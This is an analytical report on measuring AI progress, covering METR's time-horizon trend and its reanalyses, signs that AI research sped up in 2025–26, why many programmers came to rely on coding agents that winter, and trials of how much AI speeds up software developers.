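### What other statisticians found in the same data

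METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption. Using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, they let the relation between human time and AI difficulty bend to fit the data, with the same curve for every system. They tested their two models on families of tasks left out of the fitting, and both had better average scores than the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy they tried.

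The bend they found is a nearly flat stretch between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

A flat stretch would also mean that many kinds of task are about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability would bring many of them within reach at once, whatever their length. By METR's figures, the leading models passed through the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which had one of about an hour. That is too early to explain the reports from the winter of 2025–26.

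Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis did not challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. So the chart may be a better record of general ability at these tasks than of the actual length of job a system can do. They warned, however, that the trend may flatten or steepen for tasks beyond the present limit of about 30 hours, even if the pace of research stays the same.

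METR treats its figure for how long a person takes on each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

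The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that varies with task length could distort the growth rate. For example, if METR's strongest contractors took the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would understate the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data that METR has not published.

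All these analyses draw on one pool of tasks, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other kinds of work. Zhao similarly points out that METR's two releases share 155 tasks and can't count as independent replications. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Naam's figures from inside AI companies suggest that horizons in everyday work are far shorter.

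### Signs that progress itself sped up

To compare models over a wide range, researchers also use indices that combine many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Its scores aren't in a familiar unit like the human time METR uses, but that lets it draw on more kinds of test. Anthropic keeps an internal version that includes models it has not released.

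METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used that internal index and found that Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as they had before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the earlier period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR's range for the overall speed-up was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Users might not notice a speed-up of 1.3 times, but a speed-up of 3 times would bring as much progress in one year as three years did before.

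Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence for this.

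In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what that cause would require. She reasoned that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so to double the overall pace on their own they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrived at about ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

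The match is less impressive than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and squaring a rough number widens its range. Cotra called the estimate very uncertain. Her calculation shows how much work AI must be doing if METR is right about the cause, but it isn't independent evidence that METR is right.

The timing also limits how much of the first wave of enthusiasm this acceleration can explain. If Anthropic's pace doubled in October 2025, the company would have been at most two months ahead of its old trend when Opus 4.5 came out in late November. After a year at the doubled pace, it would have been twelve months ahead. The acceleration therefore fits the jumps people reported in the second half of 2026 much better than the one in November 2025.

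In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. He said the need for shared safety measures outweighed the risk of showing competitors where OpenAI stood (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, in which loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, loss falls more in nine months after February 2026 than it did in the three years before.

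Loss reflects only the first stage of a model's training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. That stage can greatly affect a model's capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

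The reverse puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but neither ECI nor MCI, a METR index, showed a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output before they answer. If so, a model could become much better at prediction but improve no faster than usual on tests that also reward long reasoning. METR proposed this in a note that had less review than its normal reports.

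The speed-up may also cover fewer kinds of task than the indices suggest. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Another test, in which models had no outside tools, showed no clear change in pace, though it had only about a year of data from before the speed-up.

### One step or a lasting change

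A few data points can look like acceleration when they contain only a single jump. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He added that one jump at the release of OpenAI's o3, followed by growth at the usual rate, could explain the difference.

People have made the same suggestion about Anthropic, that a bigger model might raise the scores once and leave the later pace unchanged. Claude Mythos, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, Anthropic's previous flagship line. Mowshowitz accepts that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue along the steeper line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the same scores and finds that a jump at Mythos combined with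 a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. That fit depends on a guess about which unnamed model belongs to the Mythos class, and there are too few points to choose firmly between a doubled slope and a jump with a smaller change in slope.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes catching up as the default explanation for OpenAI. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then in March 2026 produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break in the loss record came at about the same time. A company that fixes a two-year-old problem will improve quickly for a while, whether or not AI helps.

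A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, responds to the METR assessment by pointing to an earlier speedup. The industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled once, and the industry's pace has not quadrupled. Perhaps Anthropic's scores sped up because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, and coding agents had little to do with it.

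These accounts imply different rates of growth in 2027. If Mythos or a delayed pretraining run caused a single step, growth should fall back towards its old rate. If reasoning training caused the change, growth should stay at the faster rate. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, the growth rate should keep rising for as long as that help increases faster than new ideas become harder to find. The public record covers barely a year since Anthropic's break and less than that since OpenAI's. It makes some acceleration likely, but the cause is unsettled, so we don't know how long the acceleration will last.

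### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers earlier argued over a similar question, whether abilities improve gradually as models get larger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected charts of "emergent abilities" in which accuracy at tasks such as arithmetic stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. Nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the line, which worried people who wanted to know what the next model could do.

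Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abilities seem to emerge suddenly because of how tests are scored. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scores, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement looked gradual rather than sudden.

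The spacing of the models also affects how abrupt the climb looks. In the ten-symbol example, if each new model halves the error rate per symbol, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 60%, while the average number of correct symbols rises only from 6 to 9.5. If the chart leaves out the two middle models, the same progress looks like a sudden jump from 0.6% to 60%.

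Work since 2024 partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss rather than their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved, even when the scoring was continuous. Gu's experiments with invented biographies also found abrupt changes, in this case in the loss itself. All-or-nothing scoring therefore made many of the early examples look sudden, but some abilities do seem to begin at a fairly definite point. If so, even a smooth fall in loss could bring a new skill rather suddenly, and a steeper fall could bring several close together.

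Users often need the whole answer to be right, as with the bank transfer, and METR likewise counts an attempt that almost works as a failure. METR's trend is still smooth because it combines tasks of very different lengths, which the models learn to do at different times.

A user with one kind of job sees less of that averaging. With the slope implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures, the success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.6 doublings of the horizon. That takes 32 months at seven months per doubling and 17 months at 3.6. The success rate on an individual task should rise faster than this, because the curve combines tasks that a model nearly always completes with others it nearly always fails. A faster underlying trend therefore shortens the time a model takes to go from useless to dependable, even for users whose thresholds stay the same.

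## Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Coding agents had been available for most of a year before many programmers decided, within about three months, that the agents worked. Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex came a little later. Opinion stayed mixed for months. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, said that AI agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

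Three companies then released new models within twelve days. According to Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for long programming jobs, on 19 November.

Most people who publicly changed their minds did so after the December holidays. On 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that the November models felt like an inflection point, by which he meant a small improvement that suddenly makes many harder problems solvable. In *My personal tipping point*, a developer writing as levon003 (2026) dated the change to 12–16 January, the first week in which agents wrote most of the developer's code. By the end of February, Karpathy, Paul Ford (an essayist) and Max Woolf (a self-described sceptic) had published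 similar accounts, which Willison collected on his blog. Martin Fowler published his in May.

Even the accounts that agree on November name different models. Willison's January note and Fowler's *November Inflection* name GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5, while Willison's later accounts name GPT-5.1.

### Fewer corrections and longer runs

Willison's explanation was that Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code where "the default result was generally the right thing". He wrote that OpenAI's November models had a similar effect on Codex.

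Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. In February he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited their better quality, greater coherence over long jobs, and tenacity. He was speaking loosely and said there were exceptions. He must already have found some use for agents in November, when he gave them about a fifth of his coding.

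Ford had found the earlier tools useful but halting. After November, he wrote, an agent could run for an hour and produce whole websites and apps that were flawed but credible. He would once have paid $25,000 for the work it did on his personal website, and would have charged a client $350,000 for a data conversion he now did for fun. Those prices reflect what a team of people used to cost, so they probably overstate what the results were worth to him.

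In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months, also described a meaningful jump. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, had programmed for almost four decades when he wrote his last code by hand some time in late 2025, without realising it was the last.

In most of these accounts, people corrected the agent less often and could leave it alone for longer. The need for correction also fell outside programming. *Event horizon*, by the programmer who writes as rob137, describes a teacher who used language models to mark English homework. She told rob137 that within about a month the models went from needing a lot of correction to needing none. She no longer spent time on corrections, but she still checked all the marking.

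Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds, so typical use hardly changed by this measure. Anthropic sells the product, and it used Claude to judge which of its staff's tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

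The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code also fell, from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions. People began to use Claude Code more for running software, analysing data and writing documents, and the growth of those uses would by itself have cut the share to about 26%. The rest of the fall might mean that agents were breaking less code, although the category also includes code that people broke.

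### How large the measured step was

Test results for the models released before and after November look much less dramatic. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of bug fixes from real open-source projects. The time horizons in the table come from METR's older set of tasks.

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 138 min | 26 min |
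| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | 122 min | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 77.9% | 173 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 289 min | 27 min |

Opus 4.5 scored 3.7 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which means it failed about a sixth fewer tasks. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where OpenAI reported 58.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 42.8% for Sonnet 4.5, but that compares two companies' models and doesn't show how much either company's models had improved.

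OpenAI's improvement on METR's tasks was also small. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5, and said its impressions of the model and other test results also suggested a mild gain. METR also ran the model inside Codex to see whether the tool made a difference. The model seemed to do much worse there, with a 50% horizon of under an hour, perhaps because OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working.

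Anthropic's step looks larger, with the 50% horizon rising from 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 to 289 for Opus 4.5, a factor of 2.4 in two months. But when METR ran the same tasks on new testing software, it got 164 and 270 minutes, a factor of only 1.6. Sonnet 4.5 had also been slightly behind GPT-5 on the old figures, so some of the gain was Anthropic catching up. A programmer who used only Claude would therefore have seen a bigger improvement than one who always used the best model available.

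The 80% horizons fit poorly with the threshold explanation, which requires a gain in reliability. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, one minute longer than GPT-5's in August. METR's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* attributes this to a flatter curve, because the model's gains came mostly on longer tasks. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model had improved at hard jobs it might fail, but not at the routine jobs people want to hand over.

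There are reasons not to take it at face value. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a few failures on very easy tasks can greatly lower the fitted 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5's successor, counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours, and lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Opus 4.5's results were also uneven. According to a comment on METR's statement, it succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen hours.

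So the 80% figure could be too low by half. But GPT-5's could be too low for the same reason, and the two might still differ little after correction. The agent also works alone in METR's tests, whereas in practice a programmer can answer its questions and knows which jobs to give it. The benchmarks give only weak evidence that everyday reliability improved in November, though they don't rule it out.

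### Developers who saw no jump, or saw one earlier

One developer in an online discussion did not share the excitement. They had tried to build a note-taking app with Opus 4.5 and had seen hardly any improvement since August. They first gave the model a detailed design with a step-by-step plan and tests, then a loose description that left most decisions to it. Both approaches needed a great deal of guidance, and the agent's own tests missed its bugs. The developer suspected that the enthusiasts all had a narrow range of suitable tasks, and that everyone else kept quiet because they blamed themselves.

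Another programmer replied that Opus 4.5 was a clear improvement in a codebase of a million lines. It had moved about 2,000 lines of tests from one framework to another with little guidance, and left fewer bugs than Sonnet 4.5 did on the same job. The programmer had begun to find it worthwhile to use agents for 80% to 90% of code changes, but still supervised them closely.

Here the new project failed and the work in the old codebase went well, the opposite of what some others expected. Lambert thought agents were much easier to use on new projects than in established codebases. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the engineer Addy Osmani, writing as addyo, suspected that Karpathy's experience applied more to new or personal projects. The age of the project may matter less than whether something already defines the right answer. Existing tests do that for new tests, but nothing does it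 for an app that has to suit its owner's taste. The developer levon003 likewise found agents best at work that was laborious to do but easy to describe and verify.

Some people had decided long before that agents were useful. In *Joy and Curiosity 69*, the programmer Thorsten Ball remarked that the holiday season had apparently woken something up, and that part of him wanted a non-arrogant way to say "I told you!" If thresholds differ between people, we should expect early adopters like him, who found agents useful when others were still right to reject them.

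Lambert praised the new model but was not sure it accounted for all of the improvement. Claude Code had seemed to him to improve at least a few weeks after it began using Opus 4.5, and he suspected that a small change to the product had produced a large gain, "real (or perceived)". Osmani credited a combination of models, written specifications, reusable instructions for agents and better working habits.

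The companies had also made the models easier to try. *Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model available* reports that, along with the price cut, Anthropic removed its special limits on subscribers' use of Opus. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) then doubled individual subscribers' overall limits from 25 to 31 December, a week when many of them were off work. This probably brought the new model to people's attention when they had time to try it.

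Publicity could have convinced people who had not tested the agents that something had changed. Some of the loudest praise came from insiders, such as Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said agents had written all his code for two months or more. But Woolf started as a sceptic and kept giving the models jobs he thought they would fail. He called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models released only months earlier, and complained that he could not say so without sounding like a promoter. No score in the table improved by nearly that much, though the range of projects he could finish may have grown that much.

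### What best explains the winter

Acceleration is the hardest of the four explanations to support here. Neither the gain on SWE-bench Verified nor METR's comparison of the leading models shows a clear break in November. But three companies released models so close together that ordinary progress could have felt faster, because someone who came back to coding agents in December encountered all the improvements at once.

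Changes in access and attention explain the timing well. After previewing Opus 4.5, Willison went back to Sonnet 4.5 and worked without slowing down. This was roughly the right experiment, since it put an old model in the new tool, although he ran it by accident and only on the few issues he had left. If the better model alone explained the change, he should have noticed a difference when he switched back. Six weeks later, with a holiday in between, he was calling Opus 4.5 an inflection point.

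Anthropic's usage records also point to a holiday effect. The longest runs grew steadily through the autumn, with no jump when a new model came out, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people returning to work swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined tasks, but the number of users also doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to supervise more closely. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of the longer unattended work must therefore have come from people learning to trust the agent. Experienced users still monitored it, interrupting in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

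But free time and a better Claude Code can't explain everything. levon003 reached a turning point in an ordinary working week, while using Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a rival tool, OpenCode. Willison noticed a similar change in Codex, which ran another company's models. The change also lasted beyond the holidays. In March Willison pointed to the public coding record of Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, which showed light activity from June to November and much more in December, January and February. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

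The measurement explanation plays a smaller part. People who describe an agent only as working or not working will report a jump even if it improved gradually. But Karpathy's move from 20% agent use to 80% was a real change in behaviour, not only an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

The most likely explanation is that fairly ordinary progress reduced the number of corrections agents needed to a level many programmers would accept, and that the holidays, lower prices and higher limits led them to discover this at about the same time. Crossing that threshold would explain why someone could reasonably ignore agents in September and rely on them in January. The main weakness is that there is no clear evidence of a reliability gain at the right date. Anthropic's intervention figures cover only August and December, so they can't show whether interventions fell steadily or dropped suddenly in late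 November. They also come from staff who may have been getting better at using the tool. Programmers' impressions can't settle the question either, because people judge their own speed badly.

Users may not be able to tell these explanations apart. *Event horizon* leaves open whether gradual improvement had crossed a threshold or the models had suddenly become smarter, and says that in many ways it didn't matter because the effect was the same. The difference matters more for predicting what happens next, because crossing a threshold can produce one burst of adoption with no change in the pace of research, while faster progress should bring more bursts soon afterwards.

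### Later turning points

Willison later reported two more, and in November 2026 he listed all three. The second came in June and July with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had announced a related model, Claude Mythos, in April but held it back because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable 5 was a version that refused security work. It was available for three days in June before the US government placed it under export controls, and users regained access on 1 July.

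This time, users had to supply less of the method. Willison defined "Fable class" models as those that can solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and the necessary tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display glitch in the Safari browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and set up a small server to record what the browser was doing. Months later, he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

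The date of this turning point depended on access more clearly than the winter one did. A model of this kind existed by April, but outsiders could find out what it did only after Anthropic released a version and the government allowed them to use it. Someone inside the company would presumably date the change months earlier.

The third turning point was in 3D modelling and game design. The modelling improved over about four months and several releases, beginning with Fable 5. Making games enjoyable took longer. In August Willison had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist, which looked like a game but played very badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did much better, but its version became dull after about 90 seconds. Willison was somewhat relieved that making a game fun still seemed to require people, and he offered his September audience the same reassurance.

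In October Willison changed his mind. He told Claude Opus 5.5 that his strategy game wasn't fun enough and asked it to "Make it a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four games that he made without looking at the code and enjoyed playing. One of them, a spot-the-difference puzzle about trees, came from a single request. Several people he met at a conference reported similar experiences, but he thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was not quite good enough yet.

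This resembles the case where one weak step holds back the rest. A good game needs graphics, music and rules that keep a player interested, and better graphics alone had produced good-looking games that weren't fun to play. Once the design improved, the earlier progress in graphics became useful too. However, the only evidence is that one person enjoyed games he had requested himself. He also compared different games made with different instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from asking for more fun and giving the agent a night to work.

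Willison had better evidence for this change than for the one in November 2025, because he had recorded a failure only two months before. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, he admitted that he had no tasks left that were just beyond what the current models could do. Newer models had solved his old ones, and he had not replaced them. He asked AI companies to publish examples of requests that failed on the previous model and succeeded on the new one. He said this would excite him more than a few points on a benchmark.

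At the end of November 2026 he still could not decide whether Fable 5.2 belonged on the list. In three weeks he had used it to release three versions of Datasette, his database tool, and five of another project, and had cleared problems he had put off for years. He thought that if it was another turning point, it was because Fable could build any software he could imagine and clearly describe. But he had also got a lot done on the weekend he first tried Opus 4.5, and could not tell then how much better it was than the previous model. It took him 41 days from the release of Opus 4.5 to call it an inflection point, and 36 days from the release of Opus 5.5 to say the same about games.

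## Experiments on whether AI speeds up software developers

Most accounts of the winter of 2025–26 rest on how productive programmers felt. Earlier in 2025, METR had tested whether that feeling was accurate by timing developers at work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that AI made the developers slower, though they believed it had made them faster.

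### METR's 2025 trial

Sixteen developers took part between February and June 2025. All regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that job. The 246 jobs took about two hours each. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

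The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and felt like 80. The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at judging time. Outside experts who knew how the trial worked were even further off. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

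METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for how much longer tasks took with AI. So the trial is only modest evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but strong evidence that it did not save them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear about the other ten. The five were:

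- the developers were too optimistic about AI;
- they already knew their projects very well;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI was unreliable;
- the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

Developers in METR's trial didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so a developer who judged it correctly would have avoided it whenever it would slow them down. The developers seem to have delegated below their usefulness threshold because they thought they were above it. This is consistent with METR's time-horizon curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives the model about a 28% chance of completing a task of nearly two hours on its own, although in the trial a developer was there to help.

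Some developers may also have traded speed for comfort. A few said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. People may mistake less effort for less time, which would help explain why the developers still felt faster at the end.

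### Was the trial fair to AI?

The trial had a small sample of 16 developers, and 56% of them had never used Cursor, the main tool, before. Willison therefore suspected that the trial mostly measured a steep learning curve. A quarter of the 16 did get faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more practice than this, so inexperience alone doesn't explain why METR's result was different. The trial also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test. But he pointed out that heavy users might have become worse at programming without AI, so testing only them could show a larger speed-up even if the AI helped no more than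 before.

The developers' familiarity with their code matters more for whether the result applies elsewhere. Willison thought it was the most likely explanation for the slowdown, and developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Someone who has worked on a project for five years can often make a change in the time it takes to explain it to a newcomer. Becker and colleagues said their findings were consistent with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

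Other experiments from around that time were more favourable to AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those who got an AI tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Borg (2025) found a median time saving of 31% in an experiment in late 2024. These results can all be right, because the tools, tasks and people differed. Counting completed tasks can also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the count goes up if AI leads people to split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers list their tasks before the coin flip.

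### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the findings in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and warned that the results were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

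| Developers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same work would take 20 hours by hand. Another did none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

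Holding back the tasks where AI helps most makes AI look less helpful than it was. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving is 23%, and if they hold back all of them, it is 10%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much this mattered. The estimated speed-up was 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. Assuming that half of the possible data was missing and resembled the most favourable part of the rest, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but they could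 still be too cautious. For example, if a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, AI saves 90% of the time, far more than any of these estimates.

Developers who ran an agent also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. The published estimates also can't show whether anything changed in November, because they pool all the tasks since August.

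The developers who refused were turning down paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than give up their AI tools, which suggests that they valued the tools highly. But it doesn't prove that the tools made them faster, because most of the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

### How far to trust what developers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When it asked about speed, the median was 3 times.

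The difference arises partly because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The academic now does work in one week that would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. But nobody would have made the website without AI, and it may be worth very little. METR found a similar problem when it studied how seven of its own staff used Claude Code. METR (2026) estimated that the tool made the tasks they gave it between 1.5 and 13 times quicker, but treats those figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain.

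Even the answers about value should be adjusted downward. In the first trial, developers believed that AI made them 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80), but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed (1/1.19). If people in 2026 overestimated by the same proportion, the reported 1.4 to 2 times would shrink to between 0.94 and 1.34 times. This is only a rough guide, since the trial measured time rather than value and the error may have changed as people got used to the tools. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. The sample was also far from random, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the finished work in two of these cases, and was confident that both people had exaggerated.

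Developers may be better at judging how much AI's benefit has changed than how large it is. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, an improvement of about 54%. METR's returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time, an improvement in speed of about 45% (1.19/0.82). The two results could easily be this close by luck, since the margins of error are wide and the groups of people are different. Still, someone can overestimate how much AI helps and be right that it helps more than it used to. People who report a jump are describing that change, so the first trial is weaker evidence against their reports than it may seem.

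### Counting finished work in 2026

The newest studies measure output, usually by counting pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it makes the change part of the project.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, in early January 2026. The researchers used the engineers' earlier records, and colleagues who used neither agent, to estimate how many pull requests the engineers would have merged without the agents. Over the next four months, the engineers merged 24% more than this estimate, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance, so the gain wasn't just due to novelty. To check their method, the researchers repeated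 the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October, and correctly found no gain.

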